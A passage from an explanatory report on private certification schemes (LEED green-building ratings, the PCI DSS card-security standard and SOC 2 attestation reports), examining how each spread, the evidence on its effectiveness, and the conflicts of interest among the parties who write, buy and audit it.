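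This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 comparison cities. The two groups were also alike in income, education and the number of solar installations, three traits the economists had not used for the matching. That makes it more believable that the rule caused the remaining difference, but something nobody measured could still explain it.

The economists repeated the analysis for 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one, comparing them with 291 others. The table gives the extra LEED activity for each year that a rule had been in force. Each percentage is this yearly gain as a share of the average total per city over the whole period.

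| Outcome | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 more per year (30%) | 0.15 more per year (12%) |
| Professionals who passed the LEED exam | 9.2 more per year (22%) | 0.7 more per year (10%) |

By these estimates, a city with a three-year-old rule would have had about six more private LEED projects than a similar city without a rule. The estimate of 9.2 professionals is less certain than the others. The neighbouring cities matter because officials in a city with a rule might also have given green private buildings quicker permits, which they could not do outside the city.

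A second test compared each city with itself before and after the rule. The 26 cities still showed gains, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The gains in neighbouring cities were clearer and grew with time: 0.24 extra professionals in the first year, 0.48 in the second and 0.72 in the third. However, professionals in the neighbouring cities had already been taking the exam faster before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about a coming rule may have encouraged them. These regions may also have been turning toward green building already for other reasons, in which case the method overstates the rules' effect.

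#### Why the rules spread LEED

Simcoe and Toffel considered several explanations for the effect. The rules might have raised awareness of LEED, but then the effect should have been larger in cities with greener tastes, and in most of their tests it was not. The rules might also have made existing suppliers cheaper through practice or competition, but then the effect should have been largest in small cities with few suppliers, and it was no larger there.

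Their preferred explanation is a version of the circle from the worked example. Developers hesitate to build green where few architects know how, and architects are reluctant to learn when few developers ask for it. A city that orders its own LEED buildings gives architects a reason to learn, and private developers can then hire them.

This explanation requires professionals to attract projects and projects to attract professionals. Counting both in the same city cannot separate the two effects, so the economists looked for outside factors that would directly change only one of them. For professionals, they used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Architects travel that far for work, so a distant rule could increase the local supply of expertise without otherwise affecting local developers. For projects, they used the overall amount of new construction, because more building means more chances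 that some of it will be LEED.

Each private LEED project led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. Multiplying the number of nearby professionals by about 2.7 led to roughly half an additional private project per city over the period. Projects and expertise therefore reinforced each other, but extra expertise alone added few projects.

This is much better evidence than we have for Fair Trade, and it supports the idea that a public buyer can start a private market. Some of the conditions were unusually favourable, though. Government accounts for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, certified buildings earned higher rents, and LEED was already becoming the leading standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result where these conditions are missing. They also note that a government can lock a market into the wrong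 standard. They did not measure whether the additional LEED buildings were better for the environment.

### Do certified buildings use less energy?

An early engineering study cited by Simcoe and Toffel found that 121 certified buildings used 25% to 30% less energy than the national average. The buildings' owners had volunteered the data, and owners with high energy bills were probably less willing to share theirs.

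Newsham, Mancini and Birt (2009), in *Do LEED-Certified Buildings Save Energy? Yes, but…*, reanalysed data on 100 LEED-certified buildings and matched them with similar ordinary ones. On average, the LEED buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per square foot. But 28% to 35% of them used more than their counterparts, and those with higher LEED levels did not use noticeably less energy. The physicist John Scofield replied the same year with *Do LEED-Certified Buildings Save Energy? Not Really…*, which found no significant saving among the office buildings in the same data.

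Newsham's team and Scofield disagreed mainly about how to average energy use across buildings. Newsham's team counted every building equally, while Scofield gave larger buildings more weight because fuel use and emissions depend on total energy use. Suppose ordinary buildings use 100 units of energy per square foot. One LEED building has 10,000 square feet and uses 50 units per square foot, and another has 190,000 square feet and uses 100. If each building counts equally, the average is 75, a saving of 25%. But together the two buildings use 19.5 million units over 200,000 square feet, or 97.5 per square foot, a saving of only 2.5%.

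Scofield also counted the fuel burned to generate a building's electricity, including the large share of its energy that power stations lose as heat. A building that switches from gas to electric heating can use less energy by its own meters while power stations burn more fuel to supply it. Both calculations can be correct. A tenant who wants to know whether a typical LEED building is efficient would care more about the first, and a government that wants to cut national energy use should prefer Scofield's.

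The federal study of GSA's buildings was more favourable. CleanLink, a trade publication, reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that GSA's LEED buildings used 25% less energy than the national average and cost 19% less to run. But GSA had worked on energy efficiency since the 1970s, and it cut energy use across its portfolio by nearly 20% in the decade after 2003. Comparing its LEED buildings with the national average attributes the effects of that other work to LEED. A comparison with GSA's uncertified buildings of similar age and use would be fairer.

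Many LEED buildings probably save energy, but the certificate does not guarantee it. The criteria mostly reward design, energy is only one of several ways to earn points, and an owner can run a well-designed building badly. The criteria are therefore weak for anyone who treats certification as a promise of low energy use. Capture is an unlikely explanation, at least for GSA, because it paid the energy bills for its own buildings and would have gained from stricter rules. The government's own principles for sustainable buildings included yearly measurement of energy use, but LEED's system for new construction did not.

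### Buildings just above the line

Another difficulty is that LEED's point thresholds create uneven incentives. A developer with 58 points has a good reason to find two more and advertise a Gold building, but one with 62 has little reason to add any because the next level is 18 points away. Simcoe and Toffel raise the possibility that a government rule with a sharp cutoff could even reduce the supply of very green buildings, if developers who would have done more settle for the required level.

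In *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) found that LEED buildings cluster just above the thresholds, with fewer just below. They concluded that developers value the label itself as well as the lower running costs. Their interpretation is fairly favorable to LEED, since they think the thresholds led builders to add green features to reach the next level.

The clustering does not show which features earned the last points needed to reach a level. The threshold did some good if the last two points came from better insulation, but it did little if they came from a bike rack that nobody uses. Requiring Gold instead of Silver raises the threshold but does not change the incentive to earn just enough points to reach it.

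### Timber, chemicals and a rival label

Companies that sell building materials have a direct interest in which products earn LEED points. For years LEED gave its certified wood point only for wood approved by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international body that environmental groups helped to found. This excluded wood certified by the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American timber and paper industry had started. In 2010 USGBC's members voted on general tests that would have let other labels qualify. Product makers could vote, but the proposal failed, BD+C reported, and the point stayed with FSC.

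In 2012 USGBC was drafting LEED credits that would reward builders for avoiding certain chemicals, including some used in vinyl products. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, joined other manufacturers in a coalition that lobbied against federal use of LEED. USGBC postponed its members' vote on the new version until 2013. The version they approved still included credits for products whose makers disclosed their ingredients. In 2014 USGBC and the trade association announced that they would work together on LEED.

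Opponents could also offer an alternative, Green Globes, a rival rating system that the Green Building Initiative brought to the United States in 2004 with backing from the timber industry. GSA had recommended only LEED in 2006. In its 2012 review, GSA screened more than 180 systems, kept three, including LEED and Green Globes, and found that none of the three covered every federal requirement. It then recommended that agencies use either LEED or Green Globes. A 2014 DOE rule gives the recommended levels as LEED Silver or two Green Globes.

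A law signed on 31 December 2011 barred the Defense Department from spending money to certify buildings as LEED Gold or Platinum, according to BD+C. Two years later the department accepted Green Globes, and a spokesman said it favoured no particular system.

It is hard to know how much of this the lobbying caused. GSA had its own reasons not to depend on one private organisation, and more than 1,250 businesses and organisations had urged it to keep using LEED. But the campaign showed that when an assurance body relies on a prominent customer, opponents can attack the body by lobbying that customer, largely regardless of what the customer wants. Once federal projects could use Green Globes, a manufacturer that disliked a LEED credit could turn to a competing system, which gave USGBC more reason to listen to it.

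The wood dispute ended in January 2026, when USGBC decided that LEED v5 would recognise wood certified under FSC, SFI or PEFC, an international programme that endorses national forest labels. Green Building News' *USGBC Aligns LEED v5 with FSC, SFI and PEFC Wood Chain-of-Custody Standards* (2026) reports that wood products can contribute up to 22 points in a new building and 30 in an interior project. SFI's president welcomed the decision, while FSC's American president said only that the organisation was "excited to see what comes next".

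USGBC argued that all three programmes protect against deforestation and that only about 10% of the world's forests have any certification, so wider recognition would increase demand for certified wood. The timber companies had wanted this result since before the failed vote of 2010, and they may have slowly captured USGBC. Or USGBC may have sincerely judged that a larger market was worth a less exclusive rule, much as Fair Trade USA did when it admitted plantations. Comparing each label's requirements in 2010 and 2026 would help to show which explanation is right. If SFI's requirements had become much stricter by 2026, USGBC could have admitted it without lowering its own standard.

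### LEED v5 and the federal withdrawal

Other parts of LEED became stricter with v5, which USGBC launched on 28 April 2025 after its members approved it by a large majority. Projects must now assess their climate risks and their effects on people, and carbon emissions count for much more. According to Buildings' *Best Practices for Navigating the New LEED v5 Reality* (2025), a Platinum building must run entirely on electricity, use renewable energy and greatly reduce its embodied carbon (the emissions from making and transporting its materials).

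The new Platinum rule limits how far a project can substitute cheap points for expensive ones. BuildingGreen noted that under the draft, 80 points would no longer be enough, because a project would also have to meet specific carbon requirements. A developer seeking Platinum can no longer make up for a gas boiler with points from elsewhere. The extra conditions don't apply to Silver and Gold, so those buildings still have more freedom to choose which points to earn. USGBC plans a new version of LEED every five years, with the next due in 2030.

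By then the federal government had begun to withdraw. On 24 February 2025, a day before USGBC's members started voting on v5, GSA's chief architect rescinded the agency's building standards. *Rescission of PBS P100 Facilities Standards* (Hardy, 2025) cited the new president's executive orders, which had cancelled earlier ones on sustainability. GSA's training slides from April, *2025 PBS Core Building Standards* (2025), list LEED certification as "out". Federal agencies in GSA buildings can still ask for LEED if they pay for it. In May, GSA also removed the sustainability requirements from its rules for leased buildings. A memorandum, *Class Deviation to Remove Sustainable Requirements for Lease Acquisitions* (Koses, 2025), told staff not to enforce those requirements in existing leases.

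The Army followed by revoking its LEED requirement on 19 December 2025. It had required LEED Silver certification and had over 860 projects registered under the previous version of LEED. Under the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *LEED requirement revocation and Army Self Certification* (2026), project teams use a federal checklist instead. Projects that had already registered and paid for certification in a construction contract may continue with LEED for the time being. A federal law still requires sustainable design, but the Army's own staff, rather than an outside body, will now decide whether its buildings comply.

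USGBC lost these customers because a new administration had different priorities, and it isn't clear that any concession on the criteria would have kept them. In 2003 the withdrawal might have ended LEED's claim to be the national standard, but by 2025 developers, cities and tenants had their own reasons to use it. LEED had certified more than 15.2 billion square feet worldwide by January 2025. GSA's owned and leased properties cover about 370 million square feet, so even if all of them had been certified, they would have made up only about 2.4% of that total.

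## PCI DSS and the card networks that could penalise merchants

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security requirements for businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data. Five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, back it. Few large shops can stop taking cards, whereas federal agencies could drop LEED when their priorities changed. The networks could therefore make compliance a condition of doing business without first persuading merchants that it was worth the cost. They were both anchor adopters and founding partners, because they controlled the criteria. Merchants and payment processors, not the networks themselves, had to pass the checks.

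### How a private standard can carry fines

*Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) describes the parties to a card payment. One bank, the issuer, gives the customer a card. The merchant uses another bank, the acquirer, which sends the payment into the card network, often through a processing company. The network connects the two banks.

Visa has a contract with the acquirer, which has its own contract with the merchant. If a merchant fails to show that it meets PCI DSS, Visa fines the acquirer, which can pass the fine on to the merchant. Visa can also bar the merchant from accepting its cards. None of this requires a law. Van Oosten writes in *The History of PCI Security* that business contracts impose the standard, and the networks and acquirers enforce it.

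The acquirer is a weak point in this chain. Park and Hastings (2025) point out in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* that the acquirer earns money from the merchants it is supposed to discipline and may lose them to another bank if it is too strict. This conflict of interest is much like that of an auditor paid by the company it audits.

### From five programmes to one council

Around 2000 the card networks began to write separate security programmes, with Visa and Mastercard followed by American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB. A merchant that took several cards had to satisfy several sets of rules. Version 1.0 of the common standard, PCI DSS, appeared in December 2004. Worldpay's *PCI DSS history* credits all five networks with it, while van Oosten reports that Visa developed it and released it under its own brand. The standard's 12 main requirements, from firewalls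 to regular security tests, came from Visa's earlier programmes.

In September 2006 the five networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. They own and govern it equally, and the Chinese network UnionPay has since joined them. The council writes the criteria and accredits the assessors, but it does not fine anyone. Each network still runs its own compliance programme, with its own deadlines and penalties.

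The merger gave merchants what they had asked for, a single set of requirements covering every card. The new standard was probably cheaper to follow than the five programmes it replaced.

### Levels, questionnaires and assessors

Visa sorts merchants into four levels by the number of Visa transactions they process a year. The largest need a visit from a qualified security assessor from a firm that the council has trained and approved. By 2010 there were about 100 such firms, with 1,500 assessors. Most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead. A merchant "validates" by submitting the required evidence that it meets the standard. Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) gives these figures for June 2015.

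| Level | Visa transactions a year | US merchants | Share of Visa transactions | Validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | 476 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 to 6 million | 1,088 | 13% | 93% |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online only | 3,586 | Under 5% | 67% |
| 4 | Under 1 million | About 5 million | 32% | "Moderate" |

Claims about the standard's success usually refer to the first row. Those 476 companies handled half of Visa's American transactions, so it made sense to start with them, but they were only about one in 10,000 of the country's merchants. In the early years, Visa did not require validation across its network for Level 4 merchants. One payments executive told Digital Transactions anonymously that very likely fewer than 10% of small merchants had validated their compliance.

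### Payments and fines

In March 2006, more than a year after version 1.0 of PCI DSS came out, only about 12% of Level 1 merchants in the United States had validated their compliance. Visa had been fining acquirers, but mainly after breaches. It collected $3.4 million in fines in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006.

By December 2006 the Level 1 figure had reached 36%, and Visa announced a programme for the 1,200 or so largest merchants. Visa set aside up to $20 million for acquirers whose merchants validated by the end of August 2007 and had not suffered a breach. If all 1,200 had qualified, the average would have been less than $17,000 per merchant. Acquirers faced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each merchant that missed the deadlines.

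These fines were small compared with the cost of complying. At a March 2009 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), subcommittee chairwoman Yvette Clarke put that cost at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants. The top fine was $300,000 a year, so a company that cared only about the fine would have paid it rather than comply.

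Visa could press merchants harder through interchange, the fee that an acquirer pays to the customer's bank on each sale and largely passes on to the merchant. From October 2007, transactions would qualify for Visa's lower rates only if the merchant complied. A merchant with annual Visa sales of $5 billion would pay an extra $5 million a year for every tenth of a percentage point added to its rate. But Visa softened the threatened penalties as the deadline approached and many retailers were still not ready, according to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*. Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules* reports that Mastercard had announced no fines.

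Visa reported that 77% of Level 1 merchants had validated by the end of 2007, and 62% of Level 2 merchants, up from 15% a year earlier. But Schuman (2008), in *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*, found from Visa presentation slides that these figures seemed to leave out merchants that Visa had given more time, who made up 38 of the 364 at Level 1 and 302 of the 1,011 at Level 2. Digital Transactions likewise gives the 77% as a share of 326 merchants, which is 364 minus 38.

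If none of the omitted merchants had validated, the true figures were about 69% for Level 1 and 43% for Level 2. Visa's figures for the previous October were 65% and 43%. So if those covered every merchant, Level 1 had improved only a little, and the apparent rise at Level 2 came entirely from the change in who was counted.

SC Media's *Taking stock of PCI five years on*, a 2011 article written from Visa's side, puts compliance at 97% among Level 1 merchants in the United States. Visa's new incentives don't explain all of the rise from 12%, because the figure had tripled before Visa announced them. But neither Fair Trade nor LEED came close to that share of its market in five years, and the main difference is that merchants could not easily refuse PCI DSS.

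### Validation once a year and compliance every day

Verizon, whose security business assesses companies against the standard, publishes much lower figures. The share of companies in full compliance peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Park and Hastings quote later Verizon figures of 43.4% for 2020, 32.4% for 2022 and 14.3% for 2023.

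Visa and Verizon measured different things. Visa counted large American merchants that had passed their latest annual check. Verizon's figures come from interim assessments of its clients around the world, several months before the annual one, according to its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). Companies have not yet prepared for their assessor at that point, so the results are closer to their everyday compliance. Violino (2015) reports an earlier Verizon finding that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after validation.

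A company can validate its compliance every year and still fail every interim check. For example, it might let its software updates lapse in the spring and catch up in the autumn, shortly before the assessor arrives, which would leave it exposed to thieves over the summer.

Verizon's test is also very strict, because a single missing control means that a company is not fully compliant. If a company has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the 12 main requirements on a given day, it will meet all 12 only 28% of the time. In 2023, about a quarter of Verizon's clients fell short on the firewall requirement, but on average only 3.7% of the firewall controls were missing, so most of these companies still had a fair amount of security. A missing control can be trivial or can let a thief in, and the headline figure does not distinguish the two.

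The yearly changes deserve little weight. Verizon's percentages fit samples of about 35 companies in 2022 and 65 in 2023, where 32.4% would be 11 companies out of 34 and 14.3% would be 9 out of 63. With samples this small, replacing a few clients could change the result by several percentage points. Park and Hastings report that the fall in 2023 is thought to be temporary, because companies were busy preparing for a new version of the standard. Verizon also sells help with compliance, which gives it a reason to publicise low scores.

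Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement for the low figures. They compare the 32% for PCI DSS with 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and 87% for the European Union's data protection law. But they estimated the figures for the two laws from the number of penalties, assuming that fewer penalties mean better compliance, so a law that nobody enforced would score 100%. Their point about the acquirers' conflict of interest is sound, but this comparison does little to support it.

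### Breaches at companies that had passed

Hannaford, an American supermarket chain, received its certification on 28 February 2008, while criminals were still stealing card numbers from its network. Documents obtained by the House committee show that the company had learned the day before that stolen numbers were being used.

The payment processor Heartland passed an assessment in April 2008 and reported a large breach in January 2009. Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies and promised fines. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (Dissent, 2009) quotes Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, who blamed a "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". By her account, Heartland had met the standard and then let its security slip.

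Cheney's history, which relies on Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, fits this account poorly. The thieves got in through a flaw in a web form that was eight years old, and Heartland had passed several assessments while the flaw was there. They first exploited it in late 2007 and spent almost six months getting from the corporate network to the separate payment network. If those dates are right, they were probably already inside the company when it passed in April 2008. Either the assessors missed a violation or the flaw lay outside what the standard required them to check. Carr concluded that auditors need a wide scope, because the attack began on a network that did not handle payments.

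In a 2011 article, Visa said that large breaches were becoming rarer. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. Its chief executive said the company had been certified as PCI DSS compliant that September.

#### Was no breached company compliant?

The council's general manager, Robert Russo, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the networks had never found a breached company to have been fully compliant when it was breached. He said an assessment is a snapshot, and that a company can fall out of compliance almost as soon as the assessor finishes.

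On its face, this is strong evidence for the standard. If 30% of companies were fully compliant on any given day and compliance did nothing to prevent theft, about six of 20 breached companies should have been compliant, and finding none would be very unlikely.

That reasoning wrongly assumes that breached companies get the same examination as other companies. After a breach, investigators know there is a security flaw and can spend weeks looking for it. Heartland's investigators needed six weeks to find theirs. With so many controls to check, such a search will find something wrong at almost any company. The networks also had an interest in a finding of non-compliance, because it protected the reputation of their standard and helped to justify their fines.

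A fairer test would put similar companies with and without breaches through the same inspection. The closest evidence is Verizon's finding, reported by Violino, that breached companies tend to have lower compliance than average. This suggests the controls help, but the comparison does not account for investigators examining breached companies more closely.

The claim is also little help to anyone who relied on the certificate. In April 2008, a bank or customer could know only that Heartland had been validated as compliant. If validated companies can be non-compliant without anyone noticing until a theft, the certificate is weak evidence of security, even if full compliance is excellent protection.

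### What the criteria left out

The standard did deal with one serious danger. Many merchants used to store the full contents of the card's magnetic stripe, which a thief needs to make a counterfeit card. By the end of 2007, more than 99% of large and medium-sized merchants had told Visa that they no longer did so. The merchants reported this themselves, but thieves do seem to have adapted. At Hannaford and Heartland, they copied card data as it moved through the companies' systems instead of taking it from storage.

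Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, complained at the 2009 hearing that PCI DSS did not require encryption on private networks. He also complained that merchants had to send card data to their banks unencrypted because the banks could not accept it encrypted (CU Times, 2009). Russo answered that encryption is expensive and that a strict rule could hurt small merchants.

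David Hogan, the witness for the National Retail Federation, the trade association for American retailers, argued for a more basic change that would free merchants from having to keep card numbers at all. They could instead keep an authorisation code and a shortened receipt, which the card companies would accept as proof if a customer disputed a purchase. In testimony quoted by Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'*, he said it made more sense to protect the data in a few places than to expect millions of shops to secure it.

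Clarke criticised the cards themselves. Britain had replaced magnetic stripes with chips and PINs, and she cited industry figures showing that losses on transactions there fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Thieves then used counterfeit British cards in countries that still relied on the stripe, such as the United States. A merchant could meet all 12 requirements, but the card numbers it protected were valuable to thieves mainly because the networks and banks had not modernised the card.

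These proposals would all have put costs or work on the networks and the banks, whereas PCI DSS puts most of the cost on merchants. We would expect this pattern if the networks were writing the rules in their own interest. The networks could make the rules demanding for others and leave their own part of the system out of scope, which is a different problem from the usual fear that founding partners will make the rules too easy for themselves.

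The PCI Security Standards Council had a reasonable defence for leaving end-to-end encryption out of PCI DSS. In a reply to seven trade associations, the PCI Security Standards Council (2009) pointed out that none of its participating organisations had recommended end-to-end encryption when it asked for comments in 2007. Many retailers had called it too costly and complex. The omission may therefore have reflected what merchants wanted before the Hannaford attack showed how much encryption mattered.

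The council's defence of its process was weaker. More than 600 organisations could comment on drafts, and they elected two-thirds of a 21-member board of advisors that included Walmart and British Airways. But the board could only advise the council, which the card networks owned, and Clarke said that the standard could change only by unanimous consent. When the retailers suggested keeping only authorisation codes, the council replied that this involved business relationships and company policies "entirely outside of the Council's purview", although those policies were the networks' own.

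### Who pays for fraud

The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, said he was troubled by testimony that the card companies cared less about improving security than about "reallocating their fraud costs". When a thief uses a counterfeit card, the customer usually owes nothing and the issuing bank bears the loss. After a breach, the networks' rules let issuers recover some of that loss from the breached company's side of the payment chain. Heartland, for example, agreed to pay Visa card issuers up to $60 million after its breach.

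There is a good case for such payments, because a careless merchant that bore none of the losses it caused would have too little reason to spend money on security. But the argument works only if the merchant could have prevented the theft at a reasonable cost, and someone has to decide whether it could. Here the networks wrote the rules, judged whether the company had broken them and set the charge. The networks and their banks also had less reason to pay for safer cards, because they had moved some of the losses elsewhere. Earlier it seemed that an unaudited founding partner might be safer than an audited one because it suffers from weak rules, but it suffers less if it can pass its losses to others.

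Genesco, a retailer of shoes and hats, sued Visa in 2013 to recover about $13 million that Visa had charged Genesco's acquiring banks after a breach. Genesco argued that it had not violated PCI DSS and that the charges were unlawful penalties. The companies settled, which left the legality of such charges unresolved.

In 2011, Visa announced that merchants outside the United States could skip annual validation if at least 75% of their transactions came from terminals that accept chips. Its current programme, described in Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, extends the offer to certain kinds of encryption and to tokens that replace the card number. These methods make stolen data less useful, which is close to what the retailers had asked for in 2009.

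### The FTC's questions to the assessors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also relied on these audits. In December 2015 it settled a case against the hotel company Wyndham over several breaches, and Francis notes that the settlement required annual PCI DSS compliance audits. Three months later the agency began to ask how good such audits were.

FTC (2016) announced orders to nine assessment firms, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon. The agency requested sample assessments and details of the firms' other services, including forensic investigations after a breach. A firm that sells both assessments and investigations could end up examining the consequences of its own mistakes. According to JD Supra, the agency also asked how the firms bid for work, how much of their revenue came from assessments, how many clients they had passed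 and failed, and whether clients could comment on draft reports.

Answers to these questions could show whether companies that choose their own assessor tend to get a lenient one. Pass rates alone would not show this, because nearly all clients may eventually pass an honest assessor if they can fix problems before the assessment ends, which the FTC asked about. Stronger evidence of leniency would be that clients of assessors with high pass rates also had more breaches, after adjusting for the clients' size and type of business.

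In May 2016 the National Retail Federation asked the FTC to investigate the PCI Security Standards Council. The federation's lawyer wrote that the council failed to meet "any of the principles" the federal government had adopted for voluntary standards bodies, Fortune (2016) reported. The retailers thought the card networks were using their market power to impose a nominally voluntary standard. The council called the claims "unfounded assertions".

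### Version 4

The council released version 4.0 in March 2022. The old version expired two years later, and the last of the new requirements took effect in March 2025. Verizon (2023) counted 64 new requirements and called version 4.0 the largest change since 2004.

Several of the changes respond to newer attacks. Online shops often load small programs from other companies onto their payment pages, and thieves have learned to alter these programs to copy card details as customers type. Merchants must now keep an inventory of such programs and authorise each one. Version 4 also puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose. Verizon found that under the previous version, many companies installed their controls and then paid little attention to whether they worked.

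The council retreated on one requirement. Version 4.0 had extended the 30-day deadline for installing security updates beyond critical vulnerabilities, and version 4.0.1 limited it to those again. This may have been a concession to merchants or a sensible way to focus their effort on the worst flaws. Verizon said in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether version 4 would help companies stay compliant between assessments.

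## SOC 2 and the corporate customers who asked for reports

SOC 2 is an attestation report on how a company handles its customers' data. Nobody can fine a software company for lacking one, the way Visa can fine a merchant's bank. SOC 2 spread because large customers began asking for it before they signed contracts, and their suppliers then asked their own suppliers for one. Those customers were the anchor adopters, but accountants wrote the criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the scheme, and only licensed accountants may sign the reports.

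### SAS 70 and its misuse

Before SOC 2, vendors used a report called SAS 70, which the AICPA had introduced in the early 1990s for a narrower purpose. Suppose a company pays another firm to run its payroll. The wage figures in the company's accounts then depend on that firm's systems, and the company's auditor needs some reason to trust them. Having every customer's auditor inspect the payroll firm would be impractical. Under SAS 70, the payroll firm hired its own accountant to examine its controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures it used to prevent errors. All its customers' auditors could then rely on that accountant's report.

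*Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, describes how vendors turned SAS 70 into a sales tool, although it explicitly covered only controls over financial reporting. Data centres and cloud companies showed SAS 70 reports to prospective customers because they found that those customers worried most about security. A hospital that outsourced its pharmacy might want one as assurance about patients' privacy. Many large companies posted their reports online as a seal of approval.

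It also had no standard list of controls. Only the vendor's managers could choose which ones the accountant would examine. A data centre could have its door locks and visitor log examined but leave out its backups. Customers could then receive an accurate report and still not know whether their data would survive a fire.

The misuse did show that vendors' customers were already asking for an accountant's report on security before a proper one existed. Fair Trade and LEED had to persuade buyers to care about a new label, but the AICPA started with that half of the circular problem solved.

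### What SOC 2 changed

The AICPA adopted new standards in 2010 and divided the work among three reports in 2011. SOC 1 serves the original purpose of SAS 70, SOC 2 covers security and related subjects, and SOC 3 is a short version that a vendor may publish. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), published in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, explains how SOC 2 works. Its author, Chris Halterman, chaired the AICPA task force for this kind of work while working at Ernst & Young, a large accounting firm.

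The first improvement was a set of published criteria covering security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately). The vendor still designs its own controls, but the accountant now has to judge whether they meet the criteria, so a vendor that chooses to be examined on availability can no longer ignore backups.

SOC 2 also requires the vendor's managers to sign a written assertion that they have described their system fairly and that its controls are suitable. The accountant then gives an opinion on those claims. If the description turns out to be false, the managers cannot easily blame the accountant for misunderstanding them.

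In a Type I SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the company's description of its system and on whether the controls are well designed. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, along with the accountant's tests and their results. For example, a Type I report could confirm that a company has a sound procedure for cancelling the passwords of employees who leave, but only a Type II report would cover whether the company followed it.

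The criteria are deliberately general. In the 2026 podcast *Delve into compliance theatre*, Patrick McKenzie described SOC 2 as a "very low bar for routine competence" that firms with different risks can all be expected to clear. McKenzie is a writer and former software entrepreneur who once oversaw his own company's compliance with health privacy law. If he is right, SOC 2 works as a minimum standard, but its criteria are too weak for a customer to treat it as proof that a particular product is safe.

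The accountants' role also created an unusual conflict of interest. Large firms such as Ernst & Young were somewhat like founding partners, except that they would sell the audits and did not have to pass them. Halterman's article openly presents SOC 2 as an opportunity for accountants to expand their services. An auditor who helps write the criteria has some reason to make the work elaborate, which justifies higher fees, and some reason to keep it easy enough that many vendors will buy it. Because these motives conflict, we can't infer from them whether the criteria became too strict or too lenient.

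### One engagement from scope to opinion

A hypothetical company sells appointment and billing software to clinics, and a large hospital group asks it for a SOC 2 report. The company first decides what the report will cover. It can include the appointment software but not the billing software, and it can choose security alone from the five subjects. Managers make these decisions, though Halterman advises them to consider what the report's readers need.

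The company next chooses between a Type I and a Type II report and, for Type II, the period it covers. In 2011 the scheme had no generally accepted minimum, but the period had to be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion. A company that chose three months every year would leave the other nine untested.

The company then hires and pays an accounting firm. The company's managers describe the system, list the controls and sign their assertion. The auditor designs tests for those controls and asks for evidence. McKenzie gives the example of a company that promises to recover departing employees' laptops. The auditor learns that 117 people left during the period, picks nine of them and asks when each returned their laptop. McKenzie says the company often doesn't answer immediately.

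Even an honest test of this kind can miss a problem. If 12 of the 117 laptops had never come back, a random sample of nine would miss all 12 about 36% of the time. The auditor would then report no exceptions and would have done nothing wrong.

Finally, the auditor writes an opinion and lists the tests and results. The hospital group can see from the report that the billing software was outside the scope, and judge for itself how much any failed test matters. The report is more informative than a certificate, but only for a customer who reads it. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 interview in the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki objects to vendors advertising SOC 2 with a badge, because two companies can both have a report even though their auditors examined completely different things.

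| Decision | Who makes it | How it could make the report less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Products and subjects covered | Vendor | The riskiest product is left out |
| Type I or Type II | Vendor | Nobody tests whether the controls work |
| Length of the period | Vendor, often after talking to the auditor | Most of the year goes untested |
| Choice of auditor | Vendor | The vendor picks a lenient one |
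| Tests and opinion | Auditor | The auditor tests too little |

A powerful customer can overrule most of the vendor's choices by refusing a report with the wrong scope, while a small one usually has to accept what the vendor offers.

### Why SOC 2 spread

SOC 2 started with rules and oversight that a new assurance body would normally have to build. According to Pawlicki, state laws already reserved this kind of work for licensed accountants, who had to follow a code of ethics and existing standards for such examinations. Accounting firms must also undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect samples of their work. Later schemes such as AIUC-1, which presents itself as a SOC 2 for AI agents, cannot count on starting with the same advantages.

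In 2013, SOC 2 gained the support of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit coalition whose members included Google and Microsoft. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report* (2013), the alliance considered a Type II report likely to satisfy most users of cloud services if the auditor also applied the alliance's own list of security controls. One reason it gave was that the format's close resemblance to SAS 70 would help the market accept it.

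The endorsement was less independent than it looks. The AICPA was an affiliate member of the alliance, and the accounting firms Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PwC were members. The AICPA had worked closely with the alliance on the paper that contained the endorsement. The alliance also gained a use for its own list of controls. Still, cloud companies would have to pay for these reports, so support from a coalition that included some of the largest was worth having. Smaller vendors probably learned from it which of several possible reports their customers would end up asking for.

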